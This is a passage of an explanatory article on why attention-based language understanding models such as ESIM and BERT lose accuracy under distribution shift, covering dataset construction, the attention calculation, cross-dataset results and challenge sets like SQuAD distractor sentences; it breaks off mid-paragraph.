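# Why attention-based language understanding models fail outside their training data, and what has been tried

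## What is distribution shift, and how are these models trained and tested?

Natural language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to get computers to work out what a text means, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which words of a passage answer a question. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly done this by collecting a large set of examples with the right answers (a dataset), training a neural network on most of them and testing it on the rest. Nearly all these networks use attention, a calculation that sets how much each word contributes to the network's representation of another word.

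Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a model's training data and the process that produced the data it is later applied to. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on photo captions is applied to telephone conversations. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that by 2019 models had matched or passed human scores on many in-distribution tests, yet models with such scores kept failing on other data for what looked like the same task.

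### Three tasks and where their data came from

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

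*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how crowd workers wrote sentences for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each worker saw a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the sentence. Someone who has to write false captions for one photo after another may well reuse the same trick, and such habits can leave cues in the text (surface features that predict the label but don't determine it).

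About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus, which has 570,152 pairs. Four more people labelled each of roughly 57,000 pairs, and the majority of the five votes became the official label, which matched the original writer's intention in 91% of cases. This is a decent check that the labels are right, but it does not test whether a reader could guess the label from the wording of the hypothesis. A correctly labelled contradiction can still be phrased the way contradictions in the corpus usually are.

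Bowman and colleagues used captions partly because they help settle whether two sentences refer to the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe one event, but is neutral towards it if they may describe two. Tying both sentences to a single scene largely resolved this ambiguity. The single-scene assumption is a convention, and another dataset could adopt a different one.

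Captions are also short and concrete, with little about time, belief or obligation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The workers again wrote one hypothesis per label, following nearly the same instructions. The training data covers only five of the genres and the test data covers all ten, so models can be tested on both familiar genres ("matched") and new ones ("mismatched").

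In reading comprehension, a model answers questions about a passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. The interface prompted them to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. A common score for the task is F1, which combines the proportion of predicted words that belong to the reference answer with the proportion of the reference answer's words that appear in the prediction.

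Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The question-and-answer website Quora wants one page per distinct question. Its announcement of the Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset, reposted as Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, gives "What is the most populous state in the USA?" and a reworded question about which American state has the largest population as an example of duplicates. Questions that share most of their words can still differ in meaning. A copy of the labelled data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, marks "What makes you sad about India?" and "What does not make you sad about India?" as not duplicates.

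QQP consists of questions that Quora's users had already asked, which Quora then paired. Its first sample of pairs contained far too many duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, some of them "related questions" on similar topics. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent what people ask on the site. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) counts 404,290 labelled pairs, 37% of them duplicates. A model that always answers "not a duplicate" is right 63% of the time, so *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark that combines QQP and MNLI with seven other tasks, reports F1 for QQP as well as accuracy.

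### Attention, step by step

An attention-based model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens. Suppose the model is updating the vector for "animals" in the hypothesis above and can draw on three tokens from the premise: "dogs", "running" and "field".

The model multiplies the vector for "animals" by a matrix of learned numbers to get the query. It multiplies each premise token's vector by two more learned matrices to get that token's key and value. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. It also tends to be larger for vectors with more entries, because there are more terms to add, so the model divides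 each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to get the token's score.

The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are all positive and add up to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, invented for the purpose:

| Token | Score | e to the score | Attention weight |
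|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| running | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| field | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The last step is a weighted sum of the values. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 (really they are vectors), the output would be about 14.2, much nearer to the value for "dogs" than a plain average would be. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is:

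Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the weight on "dogs" to 0.87, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. But the weight on "field" never drops to exactly zero, so some researchers have tried other functions in place of the softmax.

In 2016 and 2017, models used attention mainly between the two sentences. The decomposable attention model (2016) matches each word in one sentence with a weighted average of the words in the other. It compares each word with its average, adds up the comparisons and predicts a label. The basic version ignores word order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same. ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (2017), first reads each sentence forwards and backwards with a recurrent network, so each word's vector includes some information about its neighbours, and then aligns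 the two sentences. Both models compute attention scores as dot products, without dividing by √d.

The Transformer, a design from 2017, relies on self-attention, in which every token draws on every token of the same input, including itself. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are Transformer encoders, which read a whole input and turn it into vectors from which a small final layer can predict a label. For tasks that involve a pair of sentences, they take both as one sequence with a separator between them. Each of their stacked layers then applies attention within and between the sentences in the same step.

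Nothing in the formula makes the model rely on meaning rather than surface features. Training sets the numbers in the matrices, and if a large weight on the word "not" is enough to get the training examples right, training can produce that weight.

### Fine-tuning and the random split

ESIM and other models of its time learned each task almost entirely from one dataset. BERT and RoBERTa are first pre-trained to fill in hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune the network by adding a new output layer (three outputs for NLI, two for QQP, a start and an end position for SQuAD) and adjusting all the network's parameters on the labelled examples. Both approaches end with training on a specific dataset.

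That aim is to make the average error on the training examples small. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a thesis on distribution shift, explains it using a loss function, which measures how far the model's prediction for an input x is from the right answer y. Ideally, the model would have a low expected loss over the distribution P that generates these pairs of x and y. Nobody can compute that expected loss, so training minimises the average loss over the n available examples, on the assumption that they are a fair sample of P.

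A held-out test set measures how well a model handles examples it was not trained on. Researchers usually create one by dividing the data at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 80% of SQuAD's articles into the training set, 10% into a development set for tuning and 10% into the test set. In SNLI and MNLI, each premise appears in only one of these sets, so a model cannot do better on the test by memorising premises from training.

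A random split works well for estimating accuracy on further data *from the same process*. SNLI has 10,000 test pairs, so if a model gets 90% of them right, the standard error of that figure is only about 0.3 percentage points. But the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, produced the training and test data, so any habit of theirs appears in both. Imagine a corpus in which every contradiction has "not" in its hypothesis and no other hypothesis does. A program that looks for "not" and a program that compares the two sentences would identify contradictions equally well on any random split of that corpus, however large, but they could behave completely differently on other data. A high score on the split therefore guarantees nothing about other data. Michel makes the general point that the standard guarantees assume a fixed distribution and do not hold outside it.

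### What can shift

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x with label y. It factors into P(x), which says what inputs turn up, and P(y|x), which says what label a given input gets:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and test, and the factors show where the difference can lie.

If only P(x) changes, the shift is called covariate shift: the inputs look different, but the task stays the same. For example, a model trained on captions such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing" may be given a transcribed phone call full of "well i guess" and "you know", but "entails" means the same thing in both.

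If P(y|x) changes, the same input gets a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The NLI sentence pair about two sinking boats is another example. Annotators who assume both sentences describe the same event label the pair a contradiction, while those who don't label it neutral. A poor score under this kind of shift does not necessarily reflect a flaw in the model. In Michel's extreme case, every label in the test set is flipped, so a model that does well on the training distribution must do badly on the test set.

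The correlation between a cue and the label can also change. Michel notes that SNLI's workers often made a hypothesis contradictory by adding a negation such as "not" or "never". In a made-up example, 70% of training hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, but only 33% are in a new dataset. On those examples, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation would drop from 70% to 33% accuracy, while a model that compares the two sentences would not lose accuracy.

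Not one pair need have changed its label for this to happen. Let c stand for the presence of the cue. Then

P(y|c) = Σ P(y|x) P(x|c)

where the sum runs over all the inputs that contain the cue. Hold P(y|x) fixed, change the mixture of inputs in which negations turn up, and the left-hand side moves. Formally, then, the cue case is a change in P(x), and Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, classify it so. They define a biased feature as one that helps to predict the label in the training distribution but is irrelevant to the task in the true one.

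A change of genre or topic can occur without a change in how a cue such as negation relates to the label, and vice versa. MNLI's mismatched test replaces travel guides with fundraising letters, which changes P(x), but workers wrote the hypotheses for both genres in response to the same sort of request. If they tended to use negation when writing contradictions, that habit may well carry over to the new genres, and a model that relies on negation could still do well on the test.

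Real datasets usually differ in more than one respect, and researchers don't use the same terms for these differences. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in P(y|x), whereas Michel uses it to mean a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each label. Those frequencies can change greatly. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) used every possible pair of questions from a test portion of QQP, instead of only the pairs Quora had selected, and found that about 1 in 200,000 were duplicates.

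Whatever has shifted, researchers usually measure a model's accuracy on the new data. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) define robustness this way in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, and sort the tests by where the new data come from. Some shifts occur naturally, as when another team collects its own examples for the same task. Others are synthetic, meaning that a researcher deliberately alters inputs to see what makes the model fail. At the time of the survey, few researchers had studied whether a model that withstands one kind of shift also withstands the other.

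## How much accuracy is lost on a different dataset for the same task?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models across NLI Benchmarks*, fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and tested it on three NLI datasets. BERT got 90.4% of the pairs right on SNLI, 75.5% on MultiNLI and 56.9% on SICK, an older dataset. Other researchers have found losses in reading comprehension and several other tasks, ranging from almost nothing to more than half of the original score. Such a loss isn't necessarily the model's fault, because the second dataset may be harder or its annotators may have followed different rules.

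### Natural language inference

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined. BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a vector separately and then compare the vectors. ESIM uses attention between the sentences, and KIM adds information from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The other two are ESIM combined with ELMo, a pre-trained language model, and the smaller version of BERT, which is also pre-trained. They used SICK (2014) only for testing. Its makers generated its 9,840 sentence pairs automatically from descriptions of photos and videos.

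The table gives accuracy in percent, with the training set before the arrow and the test set after it.

| Model | SNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 47.9 |
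| KIM | 88.6 | 68.5 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 69.1 | 80.2 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 55.0 |

Across all tests, accuracy averaged 24.9 points lower on a different dataset than on the model's own. BERT had the smallest drop, 3.6 points (84.0 to 80.4), when it moved from MultiNLI to SNLI.

That figure understates the loss, because SNLI is the easier test. Every model scores higher when trained and tested on SNLI than when trained and tested on MultiNLI. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. On the SNLI test, BERT scores 90.4% after training on SNLI and 80.4% after training on MultiNLI, a loss of 10.0 points. On the MultiNLI test, it loses 8.5 points when trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. ESIM loses 21.6 points on SNLI and 17.6 on MultiNLI, and ESIM with ELMo loses 19.5 and 16.0.

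BERT therefore roughly halved the loss between these two datasets, while adding ELMo to ESIM made little difference. Pre-training probably explains much of BERT's advantage, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because BERT and ESIM also have different architectures. The fixed-test comparison also weakens Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's conclusion that training on many genres helps. They point out that models lose less accuracy going from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI, but with the test set held fixed, the models trained on MultiNLI lose slightly more.

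BERT's advantage over ESIM almost disappeared on SICK. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 56.9% and ESIM 54.3%. Training BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI together (about 943,000 pairs) raised its score only to 59.1%. SICK is fairly close to SNLI in subject matter, since both draw on captions of Flickr photos. MultiNLI's subjects are much further from SNLI's, but its workers wrote hypotheses to nearly the same instructions. In this experiment, how people built and labelled a dataset mattered more than what its sentences were about.

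### Reading comprehension

Reading-comprehension datasets often differ in where the passages come from, who wrote the questions and what the writers could see. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tried to change only the source of the passages. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure, with the same interface, instructions and worker qualifications, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. To compare the models with humans, the researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

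| New test set | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Average drop for humans (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set was there to rule out another explanation. By 2020, developers had been testing models against the same SQuAD test set for almost four years, so they might have tuned their models to its quirks. Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's loss on the old test set S and on a new one S′ into three parts:

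L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_D and L_D′ are the expected losses over the distributions behind the two test sets. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set, the second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is sampling error, which was about ±0.6 F1 points on the new Wikipedia set. New articles from the same source hardly change the distribution, so heavy tuning to the old test set would have caused a large drop on the new Wikipedia set. The drop was small, so the change of text remains the main explanation for the results on Reddit and Amazon.

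Better models lost less accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, BiDAF, a model from 2016, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while the large version of BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8. BERT still scored more than 11 points below the human score of 92.1.

Moving to a dataset that somebody else designed costs more. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on each of five datasets and tested every resulting model on all five. They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions with no answer in the passage. The questions in TriviaQA come from trivia enthusiasts, and those in Natural Questions come from Google searches. For QuAC, one crowd worker questioned another about a Wikipedia article, and for NewsQA, workers wrote questions after seeing only the headline and summary of a news story. The scores are F1:

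| Training set | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Each column shows results on a single test set. On SQuAD 2.0, models trained on one of the other datasets score 22 to 36 points lower than the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 itself. Every model does badly on QuAC, including the one trained on it, probably because Sen and Saffari treated each question separately, although many depend on earlier turns of the conversation. Data preparation like this can matter as much as the choice of model. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) reports an F1 of 56.2 for a BERT model trained on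 SQuAD and tested on QuAC, compared with Sen and Saffari's 20.2.

### GLUE-X

The GLUE benchmark tests models only on data much like their training data. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training sets for eight GLUE tasks and added 15 out-of-distribution test sets. For example, models trained on film reviews were tested on product reviews, and models trained on QQP were tested on paraphrases from Twitter and from MRPC, a smaller paraphrase dataset.

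All the fine-tuned models lost accuracy. The best of them, an encoder called ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the original tests and 74.6 on the new ones, a loss of 14.6 points. Human annotators, who saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, went from 87.1 to 80.1, so ELECTRA-large scored above them on the original tests but below them on the new ones.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In sentiment analysis, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7 on the new data and people scored 92.4. The hardest task was judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the model scored 37.9 and people scored 59.0 on a scale that measures correlation with the right answers. The best model beat the human score on three of the eight tasks, although Yang and colleagues describe the human figures for three of the others as provisional. One of the 15 test sets is a challenge set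 (one designed so that a suspected cue gives the wrong answer), so the benchmark doesn't measure only naturally occurring shifts.

### Effective robustness

The relationship between models' original SQuAD scores and their scores on new data is close to linear. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, the original score accounted for 99% of the variation in scores on the new Wikipedia set and 89% on the Amazon set. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews.

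*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in image classification, across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. The pattern helps when choosing a model, because the one that scores highest on the original test will usually be near the top on the new one. But a model can improve on both tests just by moving up the line, and researchers who claim to have made a model more robust usually mean more than that.

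*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced a measure called effective robustness. Let β(x) be the accuracy on the new data that the line predicts for a model with accuracy x on the original data. The effective robustness of a model f is the height of its point above that line:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new data − β(accuracy of f on the original data)

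Suppose the line predicts 60% on the new data for a model that scores 80% on the original test, and 74% for one that scores 90%. A model that scores 90% on the original test and 74% on the new data has an effective robustness of zero. A model that scores 80% and 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points, yet it makes more mistakes on both tests. The paper therefore also uses relative robustness, which is how much a remedy changes accuracy on the new data. A useful remedy should improve both measures.

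Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, looking for any above the line. SQuAD was the original dataset, and 15 others were the new data. Encoders and text generators fell on the same line when fine-tuned in the same way, and larger models had little or no more effective robustness than smaller ones. Two training methods designed for robustness, RXF and FreeLB, also made no noticeable difference.

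The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Some generated answers from the passage and question alone (zero-shot), and others also saw a few worked examples in the input, with no change to their parameters (in-context learning). A third group were fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer as text instead of predicting where it starts and ends in the passage. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

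A model that never trained on SQuAD has no special advantage there to lose when it is tested on other datasets. The best in-context model did about as well on the new datasets as the best fully fine-tuned model, but scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. In 2022, then, avoiding fine-tuning made a model's scores more even without making them clearly better on unfamiliar data. Much larger language models have since changed the comparison, as a later section explains.

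The line itself also has exceptions:

- On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with Google search results, gains on SQuAD brought only small gains, and most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage.
- On DROP, a Wikipedia-based dataset, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so the line has a bend in it.
- In GLUE-X, models with higher scores on MRPC did worse on the new paraphrase data. Yang and colleagues suggest that small test samples may be part of the reason.
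- One version of XLNet, the top model on SQuAD in the study by Miller and colleagues, lost nearly 10 F1 points on New York Times articles, although other versions of it did not. A model called Delphi, with five more question-answering datasets in its training data, landed well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. Many other models with extra training data stayed near it.

In theory, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy need not hold. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the label, can reverse it, so that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst on other data.

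### When does a drop point to a fault in the model?

SNLI assumes that both sentences in a pair describe the same event, so incompatible descriptions count as a contradiction. According to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves and the second describes a young child lying on a leaf-covered gravel road. BERT, trained on SNLI, followed SNLI's convention and labeled the pair a contradiction. SICK labels it neutral, presumably because there could be two children, so BERT's answer counts as an error.

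Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print ten randomly chosen errors that BERT made on SICK. In five, BERT answered "contradiction" for a neutral pair, as one would expect from the different labeling rules. The other five need another explanation. For example, BERT decided that "The man is being knocked off of a horse" contradicts "Someone is falling off a horse". Ten errors are far too few to estimate how much of the loss on SICK comes from the labeling rules, but they suggest that both the labels and the model contributed.

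Miller and colleagues also tested whether scores dropped because the new questions were harder. They sorted questions by the type of answer, by how far the question's grammar differed from the passage's, and by the reasoning required. Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge more often (about 20% of sampled questions, against 8% in SQuAD). But predicting a model's score on the new mixture from its scores on each category of SQuAD question accounted for little of the drop.

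Human scores are a more direct check, since ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers should lower people's scores too. People lost 3.0 points on the Amazon reviews and models lost 17.4, so bad questions can't explain most of that drop. In GLUE-X, people lost 7.0 points and ELECTRA-large lost 14.6. Reporting only the model's loss would make the problem look about twice as large as the 7.6-point difference between them.

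The human scores in Miller and colleagues' study show that the new questions are answerable, but not that someone who had only practised on Wikipedia passages could answer them. The participants had practised on 500 SQuAD questions, so they knew what sort of answer to give, but they had presumably also read plenty of product reviews and Reddit posts.

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, object to blaming every drop in accuracy on the data being out-of-distribution. Almost any text can count as out-of-distribution if nobody has said which population of texts the original dataset represents. In medicine, researchers first ask whether a trial measured what it was meant to measure (internal validity) and only then whether the result carries over to other patients (external validity). Elangovan and colleagues want NLP researchers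 to follow the same order, checking what a model learned from its original data before blaming the new data.

One example is a model that reads biomedical abstracts to find statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the original test set, 62.5% of the relationships it reported were real. On new abstracts, experts checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions and found only 6 were right. To see what the model had learned, the researchers built a simple classifier from individual words and a few surface features, such as how close together the protein names are. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

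On the original test set, the simple classifier reached a kappa of 0.55 when fitted to the correct labels and 0.73 when fitted to the model's predictions. On the new abstracts, its agreement with the model was 0.85. The model's predictions thus followed surface rules more closely than the correct labels did, so a fault in the model is a plausible explanation. But this evidence is only correlational, and the same method found much weaker agreement for SNLI and for a dataset about chemicals and proteins.

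### Do out-of-distribution tests reveal reliance on cues?

Researchers often use a score on another dataset to judge whether a model relies on cues, but this works only if the cues fail there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

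They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by reliance on five known cues, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance on a cue, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the cue can solve and those it can't, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

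They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. The values below compare the models' ranking by accuracy on each dataset with their ranking by average reliance on the five cues. A high value means the more accurate models relied less on cues.

| Test set | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
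| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Three of the out-of-distribution sets indicated how much a model relied on cues slightly better than SQuAD's validation set did, and two were much worse. A researcher who used Natural Questions to find the model least dependent on cues would have done little better than picking at random. Averaging the five datasets gave 0.76, so using all of them was no better than using one well-chosen set.

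One reason a model may lose little accuracy on a different dataset is that the datasets share cues. Štefánik and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same five cues. After training on SQuAD, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.2% on questions the cues couldn't solve. After training on TriviaQA or SearchQA, it fell by 15% to 16%. If a cue also works on the new dataset, relying on it doesn't lower accuracy there and may even raise it.

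But shared cues can't be the full explanation, because TriviaQA encouraged the most reliance on cues after SearchQA and was still the best test for it. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting is part of the problem with the two weakest test sets. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search results, and those in Natural Questions contain in-text references, so the scores may partly measure how well a model handles the format.

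With only ten models, a few swaps in the ranking can change τ noticeably, and the best models differ little in their reliance on cues. T5-large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average loss on questions that the cues couldn't solve was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA-large. The study also covers only cues that earlier researchers had identified, so a model could rank high on both measures and still depend on a cue that nobody has looked for.

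## What happens on inputs written to expose a weakness?

Testing a model on somebody else's dataset reveals its reliance on a cue only if the cue happens to fail there. A challenge set is made of inputs chosen so that the cue fails. Scores can drop much further on these sets than on an ordinary second dataset, in some cases to zero, but they are also easier to misread because they depend heavily on which inputs the researchers selected.

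### A distracting sentence in SQuAD (2017)

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that SQuAD models look for a sentence that shares many words with the question and take the answer from it. To test this, they ended each passage with a new sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

In one example from Jia and Liang, the task is to name the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. An ensemble of BiDAF models answered correctly at first. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

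A program drafted these sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it first replaced some words with antonyms or similar names, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a stock answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park". Finally, it used about 50 rules to combine the altered question and the stock answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the right answer.

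The test has two main versions. In AddSent, the program tries up to five approved sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In AddOneSent, it picks an approved sentence at random, without running the model. Across 16 published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent. The table shows three of these models and the human scores.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent |
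|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but the added sentences caused only part of that drop. AddSent keeps the worst result from several attempts, so it also counts occasional mistakes that people make whatever the passage says. Only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely. On AddOneSent, people lost only 3.4 points.

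The results don't show that attention is the cause. BiDAF, which uses attention between the question and the passage, and the logistic regression model, which has no attention, each lost about 40% of their F1 on AddOneSent. Mnemonic Reader lost only 29%. It has an extra layer that aligns parts of the passage with each other, and Jia and Liang suggest that this layer helped it gather the evidence for the right answer.

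In a third version, AddAny, the program searches for ten words of gibberish that lower a particular model's score, and the effect is largely specific to that model. Gibberish chosen against BiDAF cut its F1 to 4.8, but Match-LSTM, another model of the time, still scored 58.4 on the same passages. Readable sentences transferred much better between models. On AddSent items chosen against BiDAF, Match-LSTM scored 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scored on items chosen against itself.

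The errors also fit the word-matching explanation. The BiDAF ensemble did better on short questions. Of the questions it still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. The program always changes at least one word of the question, so the distracting sentence has few words left to share with a short question.

### One changed word in SNLI (2018)

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) takes premises from SNLI's training set and makes each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. Replacing "saxophone" in "The man is holding a saxophone" with "electric guitar" produces a contradiction under SNLI's single-event convention. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term produces an entailment. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training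 data.

Three crowd workers checked each pair, which left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would get 94.1% of them right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself. For the models, the new pairs were much harder:

| Model | Attention between the sentences | SNLI test (%) | One-word changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Yes | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| ESIM | Yes | 87.9 | 65.6 |
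| Residual-stacked encoder | No | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| KIM | Yes, plus WordNet | 88.6 | 83.5 |

A program that only looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%, so KIM's advantage over ESIM, the model it extends, probably comes from WordNet too. On SNLI's own test set, that extra knowledge raised the score by less than one point.

These averages are easy to misread because 87% of the pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would beat the WordNet program and every model in the table. The test mostly measures whether a model can avoid answering "entailment" when two sentences are nearly identical. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the words the sentences share rather than to any recognition of synonyms.

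ESIM seems to have learned pair by pair which words exclude each other. When the training data had no contradictory sentence pair with one of the two words in each sentence, ESIM got 40.2% of the test items right. With one to four such examples it got 70.6%, and with 100 or more it got 98.5%. It scored 96.1% on colours but 3.3% on planets, which are not common in photo captions as colours are.

Talman (2019), in *Neural Network models of NLI fail to capture the general notion*, adds scores for two more models without attention between the sentences, InferSent (65.6%) and HBMP (65.1%). Overall, they did as well as ESIM, but the results differed by category. On pairs of countries such as Mexico and Peru, decomposable attention scored 15.2% and ESIM 25.4%, while the three models without attention between the sentences scored between 66% and 81%. On the main set of antonyms, ESIM scored higher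 than all three.

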